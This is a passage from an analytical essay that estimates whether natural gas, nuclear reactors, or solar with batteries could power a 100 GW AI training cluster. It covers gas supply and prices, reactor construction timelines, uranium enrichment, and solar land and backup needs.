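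A 1 GW site with an efficient plant needs 0.14 billion cubic feet of gas per day (bcf/d), which eight new wells could supply in their first month. By the end of the year, those wells would produce less than half as much, so the operator would have to keep drilling. It would also need small pipes to gather the gas and equipment to clean it. The operator would want a link to a main pipeline too, because a site that draws on a few dozen nearby wells can lose most of its fuel in a hard freeze. Supplying the full 100 GW from Appalachia would require the region's output to rise by about 39%, from 36.6 to 51 bcf/d.

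The obvious alternative is the Permian region of West Texas and New Mexico, which accounted for about half of US production growth in 2025, when its output rose by 11% to 27.7 bcf/d. American Public Power Association (2026) reports that growth in the first half of 2026 again came mostly from the Permian and the Haynesville. But most new Permian gas is a by-product of oil production, so its supply depends on what companies expect to earn from oil. Oil executives told the Dallas Fed that they needed $61 to $62 a barrel to break even in the two largest Permian basins in 2025, and the average US price that year was $65. A fall in oil prices could slow the growth of the cluster's fuel supply even if gas prices were high.

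### Competition from exports

The cluster would compete for new gas mainly with exporters, who chill gas into a liquid (liquefied natural gas, or LNG) and ship it overseas.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US dry gas output (bcf/d) | 103.1 | 107.6 | 113.0 | 117.6 |
| US consumption (bcf/d) | 90.3 | 91.9 | 92.4 | 94.4 |
| LNG exports (bcf/d) | 11.9 | 15.1 | 17.6 | 19.0 |

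These EIA figures partly support Aschenbrenner, since US gas output is on course to grow by 14.5 bcf/d in three years, about what a 100 GW cluster would burn in combined-cycle plants. But almost half of that growth goes to LNG exports and more than a quarter to domestic customers.

Exporters are also planning far beyond 2027. NCEA expects terminals under construction to need another 15 bcf/d. Blackmon, in *U.S. Natural Gas In a Dominant Position for Decades to Come*, counts nearly 17 bcf/d of coming capacity and puts total Gulf Coast potential at about 33 bcf/d. He writes as an enthusiast for the industry, and actual shipments may fall short of potential, but his figure for coming capacity is close to NCEA's 15 bcf/d.

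If exports did reach 33 bcf/d by the end of 2030 and the cluster used another 14.4 bcf/d, US output would have to rise by about 30 bcf/d over four years, or 7.4 bcf/d a year. Output is growing by 5.4 bcf/d in 2026, and EIA expects growth of 4.6 bcf/d in 2027. The industry would have to grow about 50% faster than it does now, even with no extra gas for any other new customer, including all the other data centres. A 30 to 40 GW cluster would lower the required growth to 4.9 to 5.3 bcf/d a year, about the present pace.

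Foreign buyers will certainly want the gas. Since the conflict between the United States and Iran began in February 2026, attacks on tankers have cut LNG shipments through the Strait of Hormuz, and in October gas for near-term delivery averaged about $28.50 per million Btu in both Europe and East Asia. EIA forecasts a 2027 price of $2.88 at Henry Hub, the Louisiana pipeline junction that sets the benchmark US price. This tenfold gap can last only because US export terminals are already shipping all they can, so each new terminal lets overseas buyers compete for a little more American gas.

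### What the cluster would do to prices

At $2.88 per million Btu, fuel for 100 GW of combined-cycle plants would cost about $16 billion a year, just over 2% of the cluster's yearly cost of $650 billion to $750 billion. Each $1 increase in the gas price would add $5.4 billion a year, less than 1% of the cluster's cost. Other American customers use more than six times as much gas as the cluster would, so the same increase would cost them about $35 billion a year once their bills reflected it.

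How far the price would rise depends on how much warning producers get. Energy Now's *US EIA projects Henry Hub natural gas spot prices to fall slightly* describes a January 2026 forecast that gives a rough idea of the short-term effect. EIA expected supply to grow 0.5 bcf/d more than demand in 2026 and 1.6 bcf/d less than demand in 2027. It expected this swing to lift the price from just under $3.50 to nearly $4.60, or about 50 cents for each bcf/d. At the same ratio, a 100 GW cluster that started up without warning would add around $7 and take the price to about $10. The ratio comes from a much smaller change, so the $10 figure is better treated as the gas price under a badly planned project than as a prediction.

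What happened next suggests that producers respond quickly.

| Date of EIA forecast | US output in 2026 | Henry Hub price, 2026 | Henry Hub price, 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 108.8 bcf/d | $3.46 | $4.59 |
| February 2026 | 110.0 bcf/d | $4.31 | $4.38 |
| November 2026 | 113.0 bcf/d | $3.37 | $2.88 |

In February, after a severe winter storm, EIA's administrator Tristan Abbey predicted that high prices would lead to more drilling and therefore lower prices the following year. By November, EIA had raised its January estimate of 2026 output by 4.2 bcf/d and cut its 2027 price forecast by more than a third. A warm autumn caused some of the fall in price, but output was also higher than EIA had expected, by more than a quarter of the gas the cluster would need.

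NCEA is less optimistic. It thinks the shale fields could meet the combined growth in demand from data centres and exports, but probably only in EIA's high-price scenario. That may be right for growth of 7.4 bcf/d a year, which producers aren't delivering at today's prices, but it looks too cautious for a smaller cluster, since EIA expects output to rise by 10 bcf/d between 2025 and 2027 while prices fall. If a developer signed contracts several years ahead and added its load in stages, producers would probably need a price above this year's $3.37 but well below $10.

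### Winter

Gas runs short in some weeks, which a yearly average doesn't show. In January 2026, Winter Storm Fern raised heating demand and cut production at the same time. Gas averaged $7.72 per million Btu that month, and utilities and traders drew more from storage in the last week of January than in any other week on record, according to Reuters' *US natgas output to hit record high in 2026* (2026). Power plants paid an average of $6.57 in the first quarter and $2.99 in the second.

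Stored gas is meant to cover this seasonal gap. EIA expects the country to hold 3,840 bcf at the end of November 2026. Efficient plants for a 100 GW cluster would use about 2,170 bcf from November to March, more than the roughly 1,900 bcf that EIA expected to remain in storage at the end of last winter. The cluster could not run through a winter on stored gas that other customers rely on, so it would need its own new wells to be producing before it started up.

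Wells can freeze in a storm, leaving too little gas for every customer. A training cluster is a good candidate to be cut off, since a week's pause would free about 100 bcf for homes and hospitals, and the developer would lose only 2% of the year's computing. Left to the market, though, the developer wouldn't pause, because a week of idle chips would waste $12 billion to $14 billion, while a week of gas at January's average price would cost about $800 million. The gas price would have to pass roughly $120 per million Btu before pausing made financial sense, and the cluster would outbid households and ordinary power plants long before that. To protect those customers, regulators or pipeline companies would have to write the order of disconnection into the cluster's contracts before it was built, or require it to keep enough liquid fuel on site to run through a cold spell.

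## Nuclear power: reactors, fuel and construction time

A typical US reactor runs for 18 months on one load of fuel, so it can keep going through a storm that freezes gas wells. Even counting the weeks when reactors stop to refuel, the US fleet's capacity factor is about 92%. This steady output suits a training cluster, but reactors take a long time to build.

Westinghouse's AP1000, the design of the two newest US reactors, has a nameplate capacity of about 1.1 GW. The number needed to average 100 GW is:

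100 ÷ (1.1 × 0.92) = 98.8

The cluster would therefore need about 99 reactors, more than the 94 that now operate in the United States. Those 94 have a combined capacity of about 97 GW and produce about 89 GW on average, so a developer that bought all their output would still not have enough power.

Delivering the full 100 GW would require 91 of the new reactors to be running at all times. If outages were random, matching the grid's reliability would take about 110 reactors. A smaller reserve might be enough, because operators can spread refuelling over the year. A cluster of 30 to 40 GW would need 30 to 40 reactors, not counting any reserve.

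### The construction record

The Vogtle plant in Georgia has the only two US reactors that builders have both started and finished this century.

| | First concrete | Planned start of operation | Actual start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vogtle 3 | March 2013 | 2016 | July 2023 |
| Vogtle 4 | November 2013 | 2017 | April 2024 |

The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, wrote in 2024 that the project was seven years late and $17 billion over budget. The original estimate was about $14 billion, so the final cost was about $31 billion, or $14,000 per kilowatt. Totals that include more of the financing reach about $35 billion.

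Each Vogtle reactor took a little over ten years to build from first concrete, so IFP's figure of more than 14 years must include early site work. Situational Awareness allows a decade for a new gigawatt-class nuclear plant, which matches the construction time at Vogtle, the only recent American example.

Some nuclear plants of the 1960s took as little as four years to build and cost about a sixth as much per kilowatt as Vogtle, adjusted for inflation. IFP blames higher labour costs and constant changes in regulation. In 2009, for example, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ruling forced a redesign so that the reactors could withstand an aircraft crash. Vogtle's builders also had little recent experience, because no one had started building a civilian nuclear plant in the US in the previous 30 years.

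The other attempt was a pair of AP1000s that two utilities began building at the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina in 2013. Westinghouse went bankrupt in March 2017, and the utilities abandoned the reactors that July after spending about $9 billion. Companies have shelved plans for at least 24 more reactors, by IFP's count.

The United States once built reactors much faster. Its number of operable reactors rose by 13 in 1974 and by nine in 1985. At the 1974 pace, 99 reactors would all be complete between seven and eight years after the first ones were ready. But the industry was large then and already had many projects under way, and most of the reactors it completed were smaller than an AP1000.

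China is the best current example of fast reactor construction. IFP found that nearly every Chinese plant to start operating since 2010 took less than seven years to build, and the fastest recent one took just under five. The Chinese government approved ten or eleven reactors a year from 2022 to 2025, although construction starts were lower in most of those years. Even at ten starts a year, it would take a decade to start 99 reactors. A US reactor that began construction in January 2027 and matched China's fastest recent time would be ready around the end of 2031.

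### What could be running by 2030

New large reactors will therefore supply no power by 2030. Any extra nuclear power will have to come from restarting closed reactors, upgrading working plants and building the first small reactors.

Of the US nuclear plants being restarted, the 805 MW Palisades plant in Michigan, which closed in 2022, is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, had finished loading fuel by the end of November 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026). Holtec still has to test the plant's systems, bring the reactor to normal operating temperature and pressure, start the nuclear reaction and raise power in stages.

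Holtec originally planned to be generating power at Palisades by the autumn of 2025. But inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes, and then a fuel assembly tipped by 30 degrees after workers placed it in the reactor, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). In late October, according to WVPE's *Historic Palisades nuclear plant restart may only be weeks away* (2026), the Energy Secretary said the plant might restart by the end of November, but it didn't. Holtec's contract commits it to selling power by 1 March 2027.

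Palisades has also needed a lot of public support. The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?* lists a $1.5 billion federal loan guarantee, $1.3 billion for the two rural cooperatives that will buy the electricity, and $300 million from Michigan. The total is about $3,900 per kilowatt, although Holtec has to repay the loan.

Two other restarts have technology companies as customers. Constellation is bringing back the 835 MW Crane plant in Pennsylvania, formerly Three Mile Island Unit 1, to supply Microsoft. NextEra plans to restart the 615 MW Duane Arnold plant in Iowa, with Google as the main buyer. In 2025 the owners were aiming to restart Crane in 2027 and Duane Arnold in early 2029. Both could be delayed by a year, as Palisades has been, and still run before the end of 2030. The three restarts total only 2.3 GW, and the owners of most other closed US reactors have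 already begun dismantling them.

**Uprates.** An uprate lets an existing reactor produce more power, for example with better turbines or new fuel. The Vanguard USA's *Westinghouse invests $1 billion in LEU+ fuel plant* reports a federal target of 5 GW of extra capacity from the existing fleet by 2029. In October 2026 Google and Constellation announced a contract to support 890 MW of uprates at 11 reactors, which is less than a fifth of the target.

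Some larger uprates may also have to wait for fuel. Westinghouse expects them to use uranium enriched to 5–8%, compared with 3–5% in most of today's reactors. Its factory for this fuel won't open until 2030, a year after the federal deadline.

**Small reactors** produce up to about 300 MW each, and developers hope to make them in factories and install them quickly. The NRC has become faster at approving them. It reviewed the Long Mott project in Texas in 18 months (Kovaleski, *NRC issues first construction permit in 60 years for Texas reactor*), and the resulting construction permit was its third for an advanced reactor in 2026. The owner still needs a separate licence to operate the plant. Long Mott's four 80 MW reactors will mainly make steam for a Dow chemical site, and only surplus electricity will go to the grid.

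Oklo, another developer, plans a 1.2 GW campus in Ohio with Meta. It has contracts for enough fuel to run up to five of its reactors for several years, with deliveries beginning in 2029 (Oklo, 2026). If each produces 75 MW, the five will supply 375 MW. A different Oklo reactor started up in August 2026, less than a year after groundbreaking, but it is a test reactor for producing isotopes, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOE Clears Oklo's Groves-1 Test Reactor for Operations*. This is good evidence that a company can build a small test unit quickly, but weak evidence of how quickly it could build a commercial power plant.

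TerraPower, which Bill Gates founded, has a 345 MW project in Wyoming. The engineering firm Bechtel stepped away from the project in September 2026, according to a headline in World Nuclear News' *USA, South Korea targeting six AP1000 and two APR1400 units* (2026).

Small modular reactors have a discouraging record so far. IFP found that by 2024 only Russia and China were operating any, and that their first projects took 11 and 9 years to build. The first such project in the United States, a plan for six NuScale reactors, collapsed because of rising costs and delays, despite $1.4 billion in government funding. A 100 GW cluster would also need about 1,360 reactors of 80 MW each.

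A generous total for all these sources is 8.3 GW:

| Source | Capacity | Target date | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 0.8 GW | by March 2027 | fuel loaded, not yet generating |
| Crane | 0.8 GW | 2027 (as of 2025) | output sold to Microsoft |
| Duane Arnold | 0.6 GW | early 2029 (as of 2025) | Google is the main buyer |
| Uprates | 5.0 GW | 2029 | federal target, with a Google contract supporting 0.9 GW |
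| Long Mott, five Oklo reactors and TerraPower | 1.0 GW | around 2030 or later | no commercial reactor operating |
| **Total** | **8.3 GW** | | |

At a capacity factor of 92%, the total would supply an average of 7.6 GW. That is less than 8% of a 100 GW cluster, or 19% to 25% of one that draws 30 to 40 GW. If the federal target for the existing fleet already includes the restarts, the total capacity falls to about 6 GW. The restarts and the uprates in Google's contract alone add up to 3.1 GW. Other customers have already bought some of this power, including everything Palisades will produce.

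### Ten large reactors under construction by 2030

The federal government wants ten large reactors under construction by 2030. Ten AP1000s would have a capacity of 11 GW. If construction of all ten began in January 2030 and took seven years, they would begin operating in 2037. Even at China's best recent pace, they would not begin operating until late 2034.

Poland's schedule is comparable. The first concrete for its first AP1000 should be poured in late 2028, and the reactor should enter service in 2036, according to The Vanguard USA's *Westinghouse places conditional AP1000 orders in Poland*.

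Several American plans are moving forward, but they are still at an early stage:

- The Department of Energy (2026) announced loans in June to help rebuild the supply chain for ten large reactors. World Nuclear News' *US federal loan to jumpstart AP1000 reactor supply chain* (2026) puts them at $17.5 billion and says they are conditional. Westinghouse had letters of intent from seven possible partners with identified sites.
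- In October the United States and South Korea outlined a $120 billion plan for six AP1000s and two Korean APR1400s. They had not yet specified the sites. They intend to transfer $10 billion by the end of 2026, mainly to order parts that take years to make.
- Patel (2026), in *The Nuclear Company Proposes 6.6-GW AP1000 Nuclear Campus in Kentucky*, reports a proposal for up to six reactors at one site.
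- Regulators have authorised Duke Energy to pursue licensing for four AP1000s at two sites in the Carolinas. They will look at costs and risks before anyone decides whether to build, according to T&D World's *Duke Energy, North Carolina Regulators Advance Resource Plan to Meet Growth*.

The same reactor could qualify for a federal loan and count towards the Korean agreement, so adding up the reactors in each announcement could overstate progress.

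Ordering parts early should help, because only a few factories can make the largest forgings, and the pressure vessel for Vogtle 3 weighed 360 tonnes. Westinghouse says advance orders could shorten projects by up to three years. The saving comes from having parts ready when builders need them, so it wouldn't necessarily cut a seven-year construction period to four. The loans for these early orders average $1.75 billion per reactor. At that rate, the early parts for 99 reactors would cost $173 billion, more than some estimates for the cluster's entire gas fleet.

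The Korean plan gives a more recent guide to the full cost. Its eight reactors, with a total capacity of about 9.4 GW, would cost $100 billion before interest, or $10,600 per kilowatt. Another $20 billion for contingencies would raise the cost to $12,800 per kilowatt. At those prices, 99 reactors would cost $1.2 trillion to $1.4 trillion, compared with about $1.5 trillion at Vogtle's price. The contingency would cover a 20% overrun, while Vogtle's overrun was about 120%.

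That is several times the price of gas plants, but a developer that could spend $3 trillion on a cluster might still afford it, and would find the delay much harder to accept than the expense. At an annual financing cost of 8%, the reactors would add roughly $90 billion to $120 billion a year to the cluster's annual cost of $650 billion to $750 billion.

### Contracts with existing reactors

Technology companies have signed several large contracts for nuclear power, which can make the supply look bigger than it is. Amazon bought a data centre next to a Pennsylvania nuclear plant, with a contract for up to 960 MW, or 40% of the plant's output, according to IFP. Situational Awareness cites the same purchase as evidence that its predicted buildout is happening.

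The plant generates the same amount after the contract as before. If it was sending 2,400 MW to the grid and the data centre takes 960 MW, other customers get 1,440 MW and have to replace the 960 MW they lost. Gas plants can supply this for a while by running more often, but eventually someone has to build new capacity or other customers have to use less. The plant supplying Amazon is in the PJM grid region, which is already nearly 7 GW short of its future requirement. The contract gives Amazon power but does not reduce that shortage.

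A contract can add supply if it pays for capacity that wouldn't otherwise be available. Microsoft's agreement supports the restart of Crane, and Google's supports uprates at Constellation's reactors. A buyer can also keep open a plant that would have closed, which prevents a loss of generation but doesn't increase the total. A contract's effect on supply is the number of megawatts that would be lost if the buyer cancelled, which is probably zero for a profitable plant with years left on its licence.

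### Uranium and enrichment

Natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235, the form that sustains the reaction in ordinary reactors. Enrichment plants raise this share and leave behind depleted uranium, known as tails.

The fuel needed for 1 GW-year of electricity follows from a few typical values. At 33% efficiency, 365 gigawatt-days of electricity takes about 1,106 gigawatt-days of heat. If each tonne of fuel yields 50 gigawatt-days of heat, the reactor uses about 22 tonnes of enriched uranium. With fuel at 4.5% uranium-235 and tails at 0.25%, each kilogram of enriched uranium needs:

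(4.5 − 0.25) ÷ (0.711 − 0.25) = 9.22 kg of natural uranium

The industry measures enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). The calculation gives each material a value that depends on its uranium-235 fraction, *x*:

V(*x*) = (1 − 2*x*) × ln((1 − *x*) ÷ *x*)

The effort is the value of the fuel and tails minus the value of the natural uranium. For 1 kg of fuel, 8.22 kg of tails and 9.22 kg of natural uranium, it is:

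2.78 + (8.22 × 5.96) − (9.22 × 4.87) = 6.9 SWU

A new reactor also needs a full core of fuel before it can start. An AP1000's core holds about 85 tonnes of enriched uranium, nearly four times what the reactor uses in a year. The first core can have a lower average enrichment because some of its fuel will come out early. The table assumes an average of 3.4%.

| | Natural uranium | Enrichment |
|---|---|---|
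| 1 GW for a year | 204 tonnes | 0.15 million SWU |
| 100 GW for a year | 20,400 tonnes | 15 million SWU |
| First cores for 99 reactors | 57,500 tonnes | 39 million SWU |
| Existing US reactors for a year | 18,200 tonnes | 14 million SWU |
| World mine production in 2024 | about 60,000 tonnes | – |
| US commercial enrichment capacity | – | about 5 million SWU a year |

Running the cluster would take about a third of the world's current uranium production each year, and the reactors' first cores would take almost a full year's production. But the reactors wouldn't all start at once. Ten new AP1000s a year would need about 5,800 tonnes of uranium for their first cores, a tenth of current annual world production, and mining companies would see the reactors being built years before they needed fuel.

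Enrichment is a bigger problem for the United States. The cluster would need three times what the country's plants can now produce, and existing reactors already depend on imports. Russia supplied nearly 26% of the enriched uranium for US reactors in 2025, according to EIA figures in WMUK's *Holtec begins refueling Palisades' nuclear reactor* (2026). Congress banned these imports in 2024 but allowed waivers until the end of 2027. Replacing Russia's share for existing reactors alone would take about 3.5 million SWU a year, roughly 70% of current US capacity.

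Centrus, a US enrichment company, is expanding its Ohio plant. According to Oklo's announcement, Centrus has begun shipping new centrifuges and has $5.4 billion in contracts and commitments from customers. Some of the new capacity will make the more highly enriched fuel that many advanced reactors use, including Oklo's, so not all of it will be available for large conventional reactors.

Fuel prices are unlikely to stop the project. At an illustrative $200 per kilogram of uranium and $200 per SWU, the cluster's annual supply would cost about $7 billion, excluding conversion and fabrication. That is about 1% of the cost of owning and running the cluster, and less than half the $16 billion estimated for gas. Reactors can store fuel on site for their next refuelling, which reduces the risk from a short interruption in supply.

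### Nuclear power after 2030

Long construction times are a much weaker objection to a cluster in the 2040s. If the United States started 11 large reactors every year from 2030 to 2038 and each took seven years to build, all 99 would be operating by the end of 2045. There is precedent for this pace. China has recently approved about 11 reactors a year, and more than 11 US reactors became operable in 1974.

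The industry should also gain experience before then. Six AP1000s are operating worldwide and 14 more are under construction. The NRC has renewed and updated the design's certification (POWER Magazine, *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification*, 2026), so American builders can repeat an already approved design. According to IFP, the US Navy has built more than 500 reactor cores and reduced costs by about 30% over time, which is some evidence that repetition lowers costs. However, naval reactors are smaller and have a single customer that keeps ordering them.

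However, experience abroad may not transfer easily to American sites. In a study described by World Nuclear News, PricewaterhouseCoopers expects building ten AP1000s in the US to support 44,300 jobs a year for 13 years. If ten reactors occupy the industry for 13 years, it would have to become far larger to complete 99 by 2045. Cameco, which owns 49% of Westinghouse, says the government wants to quadruple nuclear capacity by 2050. That is an even larger goal, which means adding about 290 GW, or more than 14 GW a year from 2030.

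A data centre can outlast several generations of chips, so its owner could start with gas and switch to nuclear power later. IFP expects small reactors and geothermal plants to eventually replace on-site gas turbines. But a developer that wanted nuclear power in 2037 would have to start construction by about 2030, after securing a site, a licence and the main parts. It would be committing to reactors designed to last 80 years to power chips it might replace every five years. A utility can take that risk more easily than an AI company can, because its millions of other customers would still need the electricity if the AI company stopped buying it.

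## Solar panels with batteries

A solar farm takes a year or two to build, compared with about a decade for a large reactor. Aschenbrenner treats solar and batteries as a fallback from gas and gives no figures for them.

At a site with no grid connection, the panels run the computers and charge the batteries by day, the batteries run the computers by night, and generators start when the batteries run low. A constant load of 1 kW uses 24 kWh a day. At a capacity factor of 20%, reasonable for fixed panels in Texas, 1 kW of panels produces 4.8 kWh a day, so the load needs 5 kW of panels. About 18 kWh of batteries would power it from late afternoon until the sun is well up the next morning. A 100 GW cluster would therefore need 500 GW of panels and 1,800 GWh of batteries.

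Other estimates are similar. *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025), from the energy think tank Ember, gives 5 kW of panels and 17 kWh of batteries for an average day in Las Vegas. S&P Global's *Data center power* (2026) assumes panels that turn to follow the sun, which raises the capacity factor to 28.4%. For a 627 MW data centre in West Texas, it calculates 2,705 MW of panels and 9,030 MWh of batteries, equivalent to 431 GW and 1,440 GWh for the cluster. But S&P Global warns that a system of this size couldn't fully power the site through several cloudy days in a row.

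### Why the last few per cent cost most

Covering every hour of the year takes far more panels. *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* (Vernon, 2024) modelled a 100 MW data centre with 18 hours of batteries, using a year of weather data for four cities. The same numbers apply to a 100 GW cluster, in gigawatts instead of megawatts.

| City | Panels with no generators | Panels with generators |
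|---|---|---|
| Yuma, Arizona | 1,773 MW | 526 MW |
| Tucson, Arizona | 1,477 MW | 583 MW |
| El Paso, Texas | 3,017 MW | 606 MW |
| San Antonio, Texas | 4,216 MW | 851 MW |

Without generators, a 100 GW cluster at El Paso would need solar panels with more than twice the combined nameplate capacity of all U.S. power plants. Using generators on the darkest days would shrink the array by four-fifths.

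Vernon says the generators would supply about 1% of the year's electricity, but this is probably too low. His published code leaves the 50 darkest days to the generators, but it counts what a 100 MW array would produce on those days instead of the site's shortfall. If output rises evenly from the darkest day to the 51st darkest, the generators would have to supply 4% to 5.5% of the year's electricity. Ember's results also point to a figure above 1%, since it finds that 6 GW of panels and 17 GWh of batteries in Las Vegas would supply 97% of the electricity needed for a constant 1 GW.

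The remaining few per cent are expensive because the extra equipment sits idle most of the year. pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025) reports Ember's estimate that storing electricity costs $65 per megawatt-hour. If that figure assumes the battery is used once a day, a battery used only ten days a year would cost about $2,400 per megawatt-hour delivered.

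The cost of powering a data center with solar and batteries alone tracks the worst five days of sunshine much more closely than the annual total. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports this from a model of sites across the country that have full power for 99% of hours. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same sunlight over a year, but power costs $210 per megawatt-hour at the Colorado site and $610 at the California one.

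Storing summer energy for winter might cost less with hydrogen than with batteries. *Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen*, a 2025 preprint, estimates that storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns would save a 1 GW site $1.1 billion a year, or about $126 per megawatt-hour, compared with using batteries alone. The saving is that large mainly because relying only on batteries is so expensive.

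### Solar with gas backup

The December 2024 white paper *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* examines a cheaper compromise. Five researchers from the payments company Stripe, the energy developer Scale Microgrids and the software firm Paces simulated many combinations of solar panels, batteries and gas generators hour by hour. One of them, Zeke Hausfather, told Heatmap that their design would probably be at least 99% reliable, which he thinks is enough for training.

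The table gives the study's costs, as Heatmap reports them, and calculated panel and gas figures for a 100 GW cluster at each solar share. The panel figures use S&P Global's capacity factor and are minimums, because they leave out battery losses and surplus summer power. The gas figures assume generators that are 33% efficient.

| Energy from solar | Cost per MWh | Minimum panels | Average gas use |
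|---|---|---|---|
| None | $86 | – | 23.9 bcf/d |
| 44% | $93 | 155 GW | 13.4 bcf/d |
| 90% | $109 | 317 GW | 2.4 bcf/d |

In practice, a site with a high solar share would need many more panels than the minimum. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers to Deliver Scalable Power via Offgrid AI* (Reinhardt, 2025) illustrates a 500 MW site that would use about 5 million panels. At a typical 600 watts each, those panels would total 3 GW, six times the load. At the same ratio, a 100 GW cluster would need about a billion panels, totalling about 600 GW.

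Going from gas alone to 90% solar would cost the cluster about $20 billion a year, roughly 3% of its total annual cost. The study's estimate may be optimistic, and two of the three firms involved sell services to such projects. S&P Global finds a much wider gap, with solar and batteries at $130 per megawatt-hour and a combined-cycle gas plant at $61. Part of the difference is that S&P Global's solar site has no generators and its gas plant is a more efficient type. S&P Global also estimates that the panels and batteries would cost about $4.9 billion for 627 MW, which scales to $785 billion for 100 GW. That is around a quarter of the cost of the data centres, so solar would be expensive but within reach of a developer that could afford them.

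### Why the generators must cover nearly the whole load

The 90% solar design uses a tenth as much gas as an all-gas cluster, but it needs almost as many generators because after several cloudy days the batteries are empty and the panels produce little. In Vernon's El Paso design with generators, the panels would supply only a fifth of the load on the darkest day, so a 100 GW cluster would need 80 GW from its generators. Allowing for breakdowns at the rate calculated earlier for isolated sites, it would need 96 GW of generators. The Stripe study's design is more cautious, with generators equal to 125% of each site's load. The cluster would then need 125 GW of generators, which is within the range of 108 to 140 GW for a cluster that runs entirely on gas.

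The developer would therefore face the same shortage of turbines and engines. It would also need pipelines sized for the worst day. If clouds covered every site at once, 80 GW of generation would burn about 19 bcf/d of gas, eight times the average use for the 90% solar design. This would probably happen in winter, when gas is already short. Spreading the sites across several states would reduce the risk. Diesel stored on site would remove the need for pipelines. According to the study, as reported in pv magazine USA's *Off-grid solar-plus-storage could power data centers used for training AI models* (2024), diesel would allow building almost anywhere with good sun.

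Vernon suggests leaving out the generators and slowing the computers on dark days instead. In his figures, generators cost about $800 per kilowatt and a data centre with its servers about $40,000. Making up for a 1% loss of computing with extra servers would therefore cost $400. If the loss is 5%, the cost rises to $2,000, about the same as a piston engine at late-2025 prices. Even then, slowing the computers avoids the wait for generators and the need for gas.

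Newkirk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about reliability. They estimate that raising availability from 90% to 99% is worth about $200 per megawatt-hour in extra computing, which exceeds the cost in all but one of the climate zones they tested. Going to 99.9% wasn't worth the cost at any location. Even 99% availability is expensive without generators. At a site of about 131 MW in the Permian Basin, power would cost $270 per megawatt-hour if the whole site ran on direct current, as panels, batteries and chips do, and about $330 with conventional alternating current. At $270, a 100 GW cluster's power would cost $237 billion a year, compared with $75 billion at the Stripe study's price for gas.

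### How much speed is worth

The case for paying this much is that solar can be ready sooner. *Off-Grid Solution to the Hyperscalers Power Crunch*, an article by the Stripe study's researchers in North American Clean Energy, says a well-planned project could take as little as 12 to 18 months if approvals are quick. Newkirk and colleagues assume 24 months for solar and about four years for gas, including the wait for turbines. They add the value of lost computing to the cost of each option and find that solar on direct current is cheapest in 85% of US locations. If gas takes three years, the share falls to about 55%.

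I doubt that this result carries over to a 100 GW cluster.

Newkirk and colleagues value computing at the rental price of $2.40 per H100-hour. Their figure of about 1.3 kW per chip means 100 GW would power 76 million H100s, which would rent for $1.6 trillion a year at that price. That is more than twice what the cluster would cost to own and run, and such a large supply would surely push rents down. Valued at cost, the computing would be worth about $1 per chip-hour. In the median location, solar is better than waiting for a grid connection only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61.

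The speed comparison between solar and gas turbines also leaves out piston engines, which had delivery times of 15 to 24 months in late 2025. A developer able to get engines could have gas power about as soon as solar. The argument that solar is faster is strongest when every kind of gas generator has a long wait, and for solar sites that can run without generators.

### Panels, batteries and trade policy

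The world already has enough factories to supply the panels and batteries. By 2024 they could make more than 1,000 GW of panels and about 3,000 GWh of battery cells a year, mostly in China. At full capacity, they could make the 600 GW of panels and 1,700 to 1,800 GWh of batteries for a 100 GW cluster in about seven months. Powering the cluster with gas would take most of several years' output of turbines.

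Installing them in the United States would be harder. pv magazine reports that developers planned to add 43.4 GW of large-scale solar and 24 GW of batteries in 2026. Solar farms usually have 20% to 40% more panel capacity than their official rating, so at that pace, installing the cluster's panels alone would take 10 to 12 years. A cluster of 30 to 40 GW would need 180 to 240 GW of panels, which would take three to five years of the country's large-scale solar installations at the same pace.

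Vernon wrote in 2024 that tariffs and other trade barriers raised the price of panels from about $120 per kilowatt on the world market to as much as $300 in the United States. For 600 GW of panels, the difference would be up to $108 billion. This is under 4% of the cost of the data centres, so tariffs would matter more if they limited how many panels a developer could import.

Federal support has also shrunk. Under the tax law of July 2025, a solar project that starts construction after 4 July 2026 gets the main federal credit only if it is running by the end of 2027. Most solar projects for a cluster planned now for 2030 would miss the credit. Batteries remain eligible for longer, but the law restricts Chinese ownership and components, which rules out many of the cheapest suppliers. S&P Global's cost estimate excludes tax credits, so losing them wouldn't raise it, but Vernon's estimate of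 about $7,000 per kilowatt of data centre includes one.

Solar permits have become harder to get on federal land, where the Interior Department began requiring sign-off from the Secretary's office for solar projects in July 2025. This would affect few of the sites in the Stripe study, since 95% of the parcels identified are privately owned.

### Land

The panels in the study's 500 MW example cover 19.7 square miles, according to Reinhardt. The batteries take 0.12 square miles and the gas generators 0.04. Two hundred such sites would supply 100 GW and cover about 3,940 square miles, which is a square 63 miles on each side, or 1.5% of Texas. Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels, which gives almost the same area for 600 GW of panels. A cluster of 30 to 40 GW would need 1,200 to 1,600 square miles.

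The Southwest has enough suitable land for the cluster. The study identified sites there, mainly in West Texas, with room for more than 1,200 GW of data centres powered this way, all close enough to gas pipelines for backup. The cluster would use about 8% of that capacity. Newkirk and colleagues find that the price of land barely affects the cost of power. Acquiring the land could still take time, because the developer would need agreements with many private owners.

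### What developers have built

The working examples are tiny by comparison. Crusoe and Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, run a solar-powered data centre in Nevada, which opened in 2025 with batteries that can deliver 12 MW. Fast Company Middle East reports that its power system has run 99.2% of the time over several months, better than the companies' target, and that they are expanding it. This supports the 99% reliability that the studies assume, though several months may not include the site's worst weather. pv magazine's *Off-grid and on-site* (2026) describes another project, in southern Nevada, where the battery company FFD Power is building a fully off-grid solar system for a cryptocurrency miner's data centre.

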